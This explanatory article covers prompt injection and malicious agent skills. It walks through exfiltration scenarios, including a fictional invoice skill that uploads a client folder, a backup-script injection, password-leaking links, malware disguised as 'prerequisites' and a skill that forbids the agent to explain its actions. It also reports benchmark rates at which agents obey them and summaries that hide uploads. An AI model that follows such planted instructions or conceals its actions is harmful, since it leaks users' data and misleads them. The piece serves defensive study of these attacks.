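# Prompt injection, malicious skills and data leakage among AI agents that exchange instructions

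## What do AI agents exchange, and why can a text take control of them?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can read files, run commands, search the web and send messages as well as answer questions. Since late 2025, people have extended agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anyone can write a skill, and public sites called registries let anyone else find and install it. Agents also read web pages and email, call tools that strangers have described and, on at least one social network, read each other's posts. Most of this material is ordinary prose, and because agents act on prose, a text that one person wrote can direct someone else's machine.

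### How an agent decides what to do next

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. In an AI agent, a program runs the model and acts on what it writes. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one time. The context begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request. The model replies with either an answer or a call to a tool, for instance to open a file. If the model calls a tool, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

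After ten rounds, the context may hold the developer's rules, the user's one-line request, three web pages, a configuration file and the model's own working notes. The model generates its next action from all of this text at once, and the ordinary version of this loop doesn't record which sentence prompted which action. If the agent sends an email, the program can detect that the model's output triggered it, but not whether the user's request or the second web page prompted that output.

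### What a skill contains, and when the agent reads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. That file opens with a short header, which must give a name and a description. The instructions follow in free prose. The folder may also hold further instruction files, templates, data, and scripts in languages such as Python or Bash.

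The agent loads all this in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses a skill for PDF files as its example. At startup the agent copies only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt. If the user then wants help with a PDF form, the model matches the request to the PDF skill's description and reads the whole SKILL.md file into the context. SKILL.md refers to two more files, one of them about filling in forms, and the agent opens that one only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields. The agent can run the script without reading it, in which case only the output enters the context.

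Skills are loaded in stages because a long context costs money and crowds out other material. This staging also affects security. Even a skill that the user never touches has a line or two in the system prompt, written by the skill's author, and the model selects skills by those words. Li and colleagues write the selection as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 when the model judges a skill with name and description m relevant to a request q. The skill's author writes m, which is all the information the model has about the skill at that point. But q comes from the user, so Li and colleagues go too far when they say that the author controls both.

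Once a skill is activated, no mechanism checks its instructions against its description. Li and colleagues point out that the standard neither requires a skill to declare all its actions nor requires the agent software to confine it to the declared ones. Every installed skill can therefore take any action open to the agent, declared or not. An optional header field lets an author list the tools that a skill may use. Claude Code applies this field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. Someone who reads the list before installing a skill therefore cannot know whether it will be enforced.

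### Skills, MCP servers and software packages

Language models could be extended before skills existed. ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) ran entirely on the plugin provider's servers, offered only operations that the provider had declared in advance, and had to pass a review by OpenAI. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, lets a separately run program, the MCP server, offer tools to any compatible agent. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) presents skills as the complement to MCP, because agents that MCP had connected to other systems still lacked the expertise for particular kinds of work.

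Programmers will also compare skills with the packages they install from public collections such as npm or PyPI. The three differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Software package | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the machine that installs it | On a remote server or on the user's machine | Wherever the agent runs commands, often the user's machine |
| With whose privileges | The user's | The operator's if remote, usually the user's if local | The user's, unless the agent software confines it |
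| What the model reads | Nothing, unless an agent opens the files | Tool names, descriptions and results | Name and description always, the rest as needed |
| Can wording alone cause harm? | Only if an agent reads it | Yes, through descriptions and results | Yes, the wording directs the agent |

The sources disagree about one cell, the location of the code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, place MCP code on separately administered servers and treat local execution as what sets skills apart. Li and colleagues point out that MCP servers may also run locally with the user's access. The protocol allows both, so the location of the code distinguishes skills from MCP less clearly than Liu and colleagues suggest. According to Li and colleagues, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access) on the Claude API, but with full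 local privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added isolation modes that users can turn on. Whether a skill runs with full privileges therefore depends on the product and its configuration.

A more reliable difference is that a skill can give its instructions in free prose. An MCP tool has a name and typed parameters, which the model fills in like a form, although the model also reads the tool's description and results as text. A malicious package has to include code that does the harm. A malicious skill can include such code too, which Liu and colleagues call a code-level attack. But it can also use an instruction-level attack, in which the harmful instruction is written in prose and the agent supplies whatever code it needs. For example, one sentence in a long and otherwise sensible set of instructions could instruct the agent to attach a file of passwords to a report that it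 uploads. A program that searches the skill's folder for dangerous code would find none. Researchers have already found many malicious skills of both kinds.

Packages and skills are also less distinct than they were. When a coding agent reads a package's documentation to learn how to use it, that text reaches the model just as a skill's text does.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the security company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI the same month. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that people now confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking,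 where a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, although the user is the victim in the attacks that matter for agents.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in material that the system will read later, and so never needs access to the system. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

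The idea of the indirect attack goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues observed that when applications fetch web pages and documents for a model, anyone who can write such a page can reach the model. They compared processing untrusted text in this way to running untrusted code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Delivery routes included public web pages (with text invisible to a human reader), email, images, and text that a user copies from the attacker's site into a chat. They also described consequences that were largely hypothetical in early 2023: an assistant that follows an instruction in an email and forwards private data, and a worm that spreads because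 the same email program reads and sends messages.

A malicious skill does not fit this scheme well. The CV was data, and an ideal model would have read it and ignored the order inside, but a skill is meant to be a set of instructions, which the user installed for the agent to follow. Li and colleagues note that the format gives an activated skill the same standing as system-prompt content and does not mark it as untrusted. A model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would therefore still obey a malicious skill unless it had another reason to refuse, such as recognising that the requested action was harmful or unrelated to the user's task.

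### Why the model enforces no boundary

For emails, web pages and posts, though, distinguishing instructions from data would help a great deal, and other areas of computing already do it. A well-written database application sends the command and the user's input separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database engine cannot run the input as a command. Processors gained a comparable protection against buffer overflows, attacks that smuggle program code into a computer's memory as data. The processor will not execute code from memory that a program can write to, a parallel that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws.

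A language model has no second channel. The software cuts the entire context into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes them all through the same layers. The central operation, attention, updates the representation at each position with a weighted sum over the positions before it. If one splits that sum by author, it looks like this:

update = Σ (trusted positions) weight × content + Σ (untrusted positions) weight × content

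The same learned parameters process both halves. The attention weights depend on the tokens and their positions, and no rule forces the weight of a stranger's sentence to zero. One could not simply add such a rule, because the model has to read the web page to summarise it. David C writes that there is no data and no instruction inside the model, only a next token to predict.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a proof. The three independent researchers begin with the fact that a given token has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. Then they imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

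P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9 the best possible observer would still be wrong 5% of the time. Since untrusted content also enters the sum that decides on tool calls, and since training covers finitely many examples while an attacker has endless ways to encode a text, Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

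The argument has weak points. Pant and colleagues prove that the two sets overlap for the starting representations, but they only assume it deeper in the model, where a token's representation already reflects its surroundings. The property they show to be unattainable is also narrower than safety from prompt injection. A model has this property if two texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decision about tools or refusals, however an attacker encodes them. A model that obeyed every injected command in every encoding would therefore have it. The proof gives some support to the view that training alone will not guarantee safety, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed. As stated, it does not apply to systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls go ahead.

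*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how well models keep track of who is speaking. It uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Chat software labels each stretch of the context as system text, user text, tool output, or the model's own reasoning or reply. Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text under each of the five labels and trained the probes to tell the labels apart, so the probes could not rely on writing style. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025. With correct labels, the probes classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The model identified its reasoning by the style of the writing, and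 the labels had little effect.

The same held in other models for text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, as happens when an agent reads a hostile web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is better evidence than the proof because it concerns what models do with the labels they already have. However, ordinary injections in a web page mostly failed in another of the group's tests, succeeding 0–2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time.

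Developers have tried to add the missing boundary from outside the model by wrapping external text in delimiters, labelling it, or warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these methods as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Others try to train the model to observe the boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data in which up to three competing instructions appear beside irrelevant material, and the model should carry out only the one that the prompt explicitly invokes. If this works, it makes the right behaviour more likely, but that behaviour is still learned, unlike the way a processor blocks code in writable memory from executing.

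*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as the steps in a setup guide. A strict ban on this would make the agent less useful, so the system has to spot each new instruction and decide whether to follow it, which again requires judgement about meaning. David C thinks prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges, and advises designers to limit what it can do.

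### The lethal trifecta

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. As a rule of thumb for preventing data theft, Willison warns against combining three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. For example, a stranger could write to an assistant that manages someone's email and ask it to forward any password-reset messages to him. The mailbox holds the private data, the stranger's message is the untrusted content, and the forwarding function is the way to send data out. This theft would fail if any one of the three were missing.

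The third capability, sending data out, is easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request provides it, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. He also blames the way people use MCP, since they combine tools from different sources. Each tool may be safe by itself, but no single vendor sees the combination. Sometimes a single tool provides all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anybody can file, read private code, and publish changes.

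The rule covers only data theft. An agent without private data or a way to send it out can still delete files or corrupt the work it is doing. David C's yardstick is broader and probably better for agents with many tools. It measures risk by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub, skills.sh and Moltbook

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from a few products and sites. Claude Code, where skills began, is mainly a tool for programmers. OpenClaw brought agents of this kind to a wider public. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as Warelay in November 2025, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's computer, calls an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and receives instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. Users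 commonly give it access to their email, calendar and files. By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

OpenClaw uses skills in the same SKILL.md format, and its public registry is ClawHub. Another registry, skills.sh, is not tied to OpenClaw. Some sites index whatever skills they find on GitHub. In January 2026, three months after the format appeared, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two of these sites, neither of which vetted the skills it listed.

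Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March, after researchers had found it leaking credentials. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and Schlicht has said that they check the site about every 30 minutes. In June 2026 Moltbook claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. At first it had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and a human can use a chatbot to solve the puzzle it introduced in February. Posts on Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what agents write when left alone. It is less doubtful that agents read the site. An OpenClaw agent that can open its owner's mail, checks Moltbook twice an hour and can post replies there has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, even if its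 owner has misconfigured nothing.

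## How does a malicious skill work, and how often do agents obey it?

A malicious skill can do everything it advertises and still steal its user's data. Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper, wants her invoices to look alike. She installs a skill called "invoice-formatter" from a public registry and asks the agent on her laptop to tidy up the June invoices. The skill's SKILL.md file lists a dozen sensible steps about logos, invoice numbers, tax lines and file names. Near the end, the skill's author has added a step that tells the agent to back up the saved invoices and the client folder to an "archive server", which belongs to the author.

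### One theft, carried by wording or by code

In this simplest version, the theft is an instruction-level attack. Marta's request matches the skill's description, so the agent reads SKILL.md and works through the steps. The backup step gives it an address and a reason to send files there, and the agent writes the upload command itself. The server confirms receipt, the confirmation goes into the context, and the agent reports that it has formatted and backed up twelve invoices. If Marta's settings make the agent ask before it runs commands, she gets a request to send files to an unfamiliar address, in a series of requests that all look like part of the job. If it doesn't ask, the only trace she notices will probably be the words "backed up" in the closing summary.

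The author could instead write a code-level attack. SKILL.md then has no backup step and only directs the agent to run the skill's formatting script, which formats the invoices but also uploads the client folder. The agent can run the script without reading it, so the upload may never appear in its context. Marta sees a request to run a formatting script, then her invoices, then a summary that omits the upload because the agent has no record of it. Asking the agent afterwards wouldn't help her unless she told it to inspect the script. Li and colleagues describe such a demonstration by Cato CTRL, a security company's research group. The skill was disguised as a GIF converter, and its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

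An attacker can supply the harmful code after Marta installs the skill, so a reviewer who reads the folder on the day of installation won't find it. Li and colleagues describe scripts that depend on an outside package without requiring a specific version, which lets an attacker publish a harmful version later. They also describe instructions for the agent to fetch code from an address whose content the attacker can change.

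An attack can also be split between a skill's instructions and its code. SKILL.md might direct the agent to run a "backup script" after saving, and the script might upload the files listed in a settings file to an address given in the same file. The agent writes that settings file, following the skill's instructions. Either part looks ordinary when read alone, because the instructions describe a backup step and the script contains a normal upload function. Marta sees a request to run a backup script and then a summary that reports a backup, which looks more reassuring to her than a request to send files to an address she doesn't know.

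Marta can lose her files even if the skill's author is honest. Suppose the skill directs the agent to look up current tax rates on a public web page before it fills in the tax line. An attacker who can edit that page adds the backup instruction to it. When the agent fetches the page, that instruction enters its context alongside the skill's own steps. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, except that the agent visits the page as a step in a skill. Marta sees the same thing as in the instruction-level version, but anyone who inspects the skill's folder finds nothing wrong. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 referred agents to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

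### Where the invoice theft fits among attacks on skills

Li and colleagues sort the attacks that skills make possible into seven categories, in three layers: how a skill gains trust, what it does once the agent activates it, and how the effects outlast the session or reach other agents. They divide the categories into nineteen scenarios. The categories apply to Marta's skill as follows.

| Layer | Category | What it could mean for Marta |
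|---|---|---|
| Delivery and trust | Supply chain compromise | The skill's name closely resembles that of a popular invoice skill |
| | Consent abuse | She approves a formatting skill, and her approval also covers reading files and sending data |
| Attack at run time | Prompt injection | The backup instruction, in SKILL.md or on a page that the skill fetches |
| | Code execution | The script that uploads her files |
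| | Data exfiltration | The transfer of the client folder to the author |
| Lasting and wider effects | Persistence | The skill writes the backup rule into a file that the agent reads at every start |
| | Multi-agent propagation | Her agent passes the rule on to an agent that never installed the skill |

Li and colleagues' categories overlap more than their scheme suggests. They intend to separate scenarios by route of attack rather than consequence, but data exfiltration is a consequence, and the backup step belongs under both prompt injection and exfiltration. They also include some scenarios that follow from the format's design but have not yet been reported, and they mark them as such.

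They think developers could fix injection through a fetched page without changing the skills standard, but they see no comparable fix for an instruction planted by the skill's own author. To recognise such an instruction, a reviewer or a model would have to know what the skill is supposed to do, and the only statement of that is a short description by the same author.

### The first demonstration

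In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) tried the backup trick in October 2025, the month Anthropic introduced skills. They took Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint files and added a one-line instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide.

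Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill, and asked twice more before running Python commands. The experimenters agreed and chose the option not to be asked again. Editing a slide normally takes several Python commands, so this approval also covered the malicious script, which Claude ran without asking again. Claude then summarised its work and reported that it had made a backup.

The same skill failed at first in Claude's web interface, where the sandbox allowed network traffic only to package managers. The experimenters then changed the skill so that Claude ended its reply with a link whose address contained a password from the last slide. If anyone had clicked the link, their browser would have sent the password to the attacker.

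This demonstration used only a handful of runs and did not measure a success rate. It also assumes that the user doesn't read the skill and tires of approving commands. Both assumptions seem realistic for someone who wants a slide changed.

### How often agents carry out the instruction

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which has one author at the security company Snyk, turned the demonstration into a benchmark. It combines injected instructions with user tasks into 202 pairs across 23 skills. It distinguishes obvious injections, which an agent should never carry out, from contextual ones, which may be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. One obvious injection is a complete ransomware routine, presented in a Python skill as a numbered guideline for keeping data safe. The false backup is contextual, since some offices do copy every document to a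 central server.

The group ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Gemini CLI. The table below shows the results for the obvious injections. The first column of figures gives the share of 82 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in a single run. The second gives the share of 36 injections that succeeded at least once when each was placed at five different positions in the skill file.

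| Model | One run | At least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

These models are from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The pattern in the table probably matters more than the level. If every run were an independent draw with the same success rate p, the chance of at least one success in five would be

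1 − (1 − p)⁵

which comes to 58% for Opus 4.5 and 96% for Sonnet 4.5. The measured values are 19% and 67%. The two columns rest on different cases and different judging models, so this is a rough comparison, but the gap is wide. It looks as though a given model obeys some injections nearly every time and others almost never. Repeating a demand that the model refuses then gains an attacker little, and finding a demand that it accepts gains a lot.

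Agents often accept contextual injections much more readily. When nothing in the instructions addressed whether the action was allowed, Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in the table, carried out 41% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash carried out 79%. Not all of these should count as failures. An agent that makes a backup because an installed skill calls for one is arguably doing what its user wanted, and this ambiguity also protects the attacker.

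Injections succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script than when it was in the skill's text. The success rates were 71.8% and 53.8% for contextual injections, and 62.8% and 53.7% for obvious ones. (The paper's text gives an average gap of over 30 percentage points, but its own table shows gaps of 18 and 9.) In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent loads before the user has asked for anything, raised the average success rate across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. In the small 2025 demonstration, it made no difference whether the instruction was in the description or the body.

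Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) report results in *SkillJect* that seem at first to contradict all this. When they wrote openly malicious commands into SKILL.md files, none of the ten models they tested ever obeyed. Agents also refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions in malicious skills collected from public sites.

A program then rewrote the wording of each skill after every failed attempt, while the harmful script stayed the same. An attempt succeeded if the agent ran the script. The average success rate across four models in Claude Code rose from zero to 80.7%, with individual rates from 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% for GLM-4.7. In OpenClaw the average was 80.5%. On a smaller set of 30 skills, the stronger GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran the script in 28.7% and 29.2% of cases, while four other recent models did so in 74% to 96%.

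The zero result is compatible with the rates in SKILL-INJECT because even the obvious injections there are disguised as routine guidance. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of wording by taking skills and scripts from SKILL-INJECT and comparing the original wording with their own on four models. The average success rate rose from 32.3% to 69.1%, although the scripts were the same. An attack success rate therefore reflects the wording as much as the model, and a low rate for a crude attack is weak evidence of safety.

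In Jia and colleagues' tests, the attacking program could tune its skills on the model it was attacking. Skills tuned on GLM-4.7 and moved unchanged to other models worked less often. They succeeded 49.8% of the time on GPT-5-mini, against 83.8% for skills tuned on that model, and 35.8% against 47.0% on Sonnet 4.6. But attackers can rent access to most of these models, so they could tune skills on them too. On 20 other requests for the same skill, which the program had not used for tuning, GLM-4.7 still ran the script in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of attack.

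### Old malware in a new wrapper

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills to test scanners that detect them. A language model without the usual refusals wrote 3,214 of these. A coding agent then ran each one on an isolated machine while monitoring software recorded file access, processes and network connections. The group kept a skill only if this test confirmed that it was malicious.

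They kept 94.5% of the code-level candidates, 91.9% of the mixed ones and 75.8% of the instruction-level ones. The lowest rate, 62.5%, was for instructions in hidden text or invisible characters. These rates show how many candidates eventually passed, not how often agents obeyed them. A failed skill could be rewritten up to three times, and an instruction-level skill passed even when the agent noticed the injection and refused it. The share of instruction-level skills that an agent obeyed must therefore have been lower than 75.8%, but we can't tell by how much. The figures do support the conclusion that harmful code works more predictably than harmful prose. A script does the same thing each time it runs, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it.

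Another 703 skills in the collection came from real attackers. Guo and colleagues compared them with malware from package registries and found that their contents were mostly similar. In one example, a PyPI package and a calculator skill contain the same reverse shell, which is code that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The only meaningful difference is the network address. Credential theft, file theft and malware downloads are also common in attacks through package registries.

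A malicious package usually acts when a programmer installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill acts while an agent is working on a task the user requested. Its harmful steps can therefore pass as progress on that task. For example, reading a password file looks like setting up a login, and running a downloaded program looks like preparing a tool. Of the 703 skills, 607 required the user or agent to first install a "prerequisite" that was the malware, a trick borrowed from phishing emails.

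These false prerequisites are also hard to classify. Guo and colleagues count most of the 703 skills as code injection and describe prompt injection as nearly absent among them, yet they illustrate prompt injection with a skill that uses this kind of prerequisite. The malware does the damage, but a sentence in SKILL.md gets the agent to fetch it, so the mixed category would fit many of these skills better. Comparisons between counts of code-level and instruction-level attacks therefore depend on how researchers classified such cases. Two accounts uploaded 569 of the 703 skills, so the sample reflects the habits of very few attackers.

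Only twelve of the 703 skills had no real counterpart among malicious packages. These targeted the agent itself by rewriting its goals or changing how it ranks instructions. One, presented as a mobile app builder, opened with a "mandatory response policy" that restricted the agent to running commands and forbade it to explain what it was doing, so a user would not have received even a misleading summary like Marta's.

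### Can a model learn to refuse?

The main attempt to teach models which instructions to obey is called the instruction hierarchy. Developers rank the sources of text, with the system prompt at the top, the user below it, and tool results such as web pages and emails at the bottom. They then train the model on examples in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked text. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, and the email contains an order to forward her whole inbox, a model with this training should summarise the email without forwarding the inbox.

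OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge, a set of exercises made for such training. The model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in tests where the user contradicts the system prompt, and from 0.83 to 0.95 where the user contradicts the developer. Where the developer contradicts the system prompt, the score stayed at 0.86. But the model's win rate in a comparison of chat answers fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

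Skills fit badly into any such ranking. If the model ranks SKILL.md at the bottom, with web pages, it should follow none of the file's instructions, and Marta's invoices don't get formatted. If it ranks SKILL.md with the system prompt, as the format does, the backup step outranks Marta's own instructions. A rank in between would help only when the skill's instructions conflict with someone else's, and the backup step causes no such conflict because Marta asked for tidy invoices and never mentioned backups.

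Schmotz and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between instructions and other instructions. To refuse the backup step, a model would need information that the hierarchy doesn't provide, such as the fact that Marta's firm has no archive server, or that formatting an invoice doesn't require the whole client folder.

To supply the missing contradiction, Schmotz and colleagues added a rule to the system prompt that prohibited the action requested by their contextual injections. Three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini) still carried it out in 26.1% of cases on average, compared with 46.8% without any rule. This is perhaps the benchmark's fairest measure of failure, because the action was clearly unauthorised. When the rule instead expressly permitted the action, obeying the skill was correct, but the agents did so in only 43.1% of cases. The rules evidently had some effect,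 since a prohibition lowered the rate much further than a permission did, but the agents applied them poorly.

Even precise warnings don't seem to stop all the attacks. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a warning that named the exact injection it would face, which no real defender could do. The attack success rate over 139 cases fell from 36.0% to 23.0%. A general security policy of 48 rules lowered it to 26.6%, so naming the injection reduced the rate by only 3.6 percentage points more. Sonnet 4.5 is an older model, and a stronger one may well follow such warnings better.

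### What the model makers' own tests measure

Newer models resist injection better, at least in the tests their makers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content, which matter more for an agent with skills and web access, succeeded more often.

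A single model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in more than 99% of cases after about 25 attempts, so here too the attack worked quickly in some cases and failed all 200 times in roughly a fifth of them.

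In the SkillJect experiments, Opus 4.6 ran the hidden script in 29.2% of cases. The two groups tested different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the zero in the coding environment clearly did not carry over to skills, even though Claude Code is also a coding environment. Neither SKILL-INJECT nor SkillJect includes Opus 5, so they don't show how far its resistance to hostile web pages extends to hostile skills. The browser scenarios can't show this either, because skills, unlike web pages, are supposed to give the agent instructions. A model's resistance to hostile text also doesn't protect it against a script whose code it never reads.

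Results from different companies are also hard to compare. VentureBeat described how the published tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ. For example, Meta's protective software, which runs separately from the model, cut the attack success rate on a public benchmark of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. That figure measures the software's effect, while the Opus 5 figures are for a model in its maker's own products.

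Even a rate near zero can mean real losses. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate, which Opus 4.5 achieved in its browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, "still represents meaningful risk". Whoever writes a popular skill gets a new attempt with every installation. If a thousand people installed Marta's skill and their agents obeyed it 2% of the time on first use, about twenty of them would lose their files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This caveat is about alignment tests, but it also applies to prompt injection.

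In most of these tests, the attackers also stop improving their attacks when the test ends. Published defences generally become less effective when attackers adapt. Fujinuma and colleagues tested two filters that clean a skill's text before the agent reads it, using 43 cases they had picked as vulnerable. When they added four rewordings to the original attacks, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 18.6% against one filter and from 9.3% to 39.5% against the other.

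## How many shared skills are malicious, and why do the counts differ?

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they collected, or 0.16%. VirusTotal, a Google subsidiary that checks suspicious files, counted 6,637 among 35,878, or 18.5%, in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Two other large counts fall in between. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues audited ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, for the security company Snyk in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The antivirus company ESET scanned almost 900,000 skills, as reported in Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

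| Source | Date (2026) | Where the skills came from | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, which two reviewers judged intentional | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | Everything ClawHub had ever listed | 3,984 | A scanner flagged the skill and a reviewer confirmed it | 76 (1.9%) |
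| ESET, in Help Net Security | March to May | Skills that ESET scanned | Nearly 900,000 | ESET rated the skill malicious and not merely suspicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| VirusTotal | October | Skills submitted to VirusTotal | 35,878 | VirusTotal's analysis found a harmful instruction or harmful code | 6,637 (18.5%) |

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues took 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. They first searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 patterns typical of attacks, such as collecting passwords or fetching and running a remote script. They used only fixed search rules for the scripts, but added an agent built on GPT-5.2 for the instructions because an attacker can word the same command in many ways. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the skills.

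They then ran each candidate several times in an isolated container, with a 60-second limit and with fake passwords and keys as bait. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 762 candidates that did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside address or contacting a site that their documentation didn't mention. They confirmed a skill only if both rated it at least "probably" malicious. Most of the 605 skills they rejected were legitimate tools that had a good reason for the suspicious behaviour, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

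Liu and colleagues claim a precision of 99.6%, precision being the share of positive verdicts that are correct. The figure comes from a separate test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, and it doesn't quite fit their own count of errors. They split the test set into five parts of 60 skills and had 0.6 false alarms per part on average. If each part contained 30 malicious skills and the method caught all of them, the precision would be

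30 / (30 + 0.6) = 98.0%

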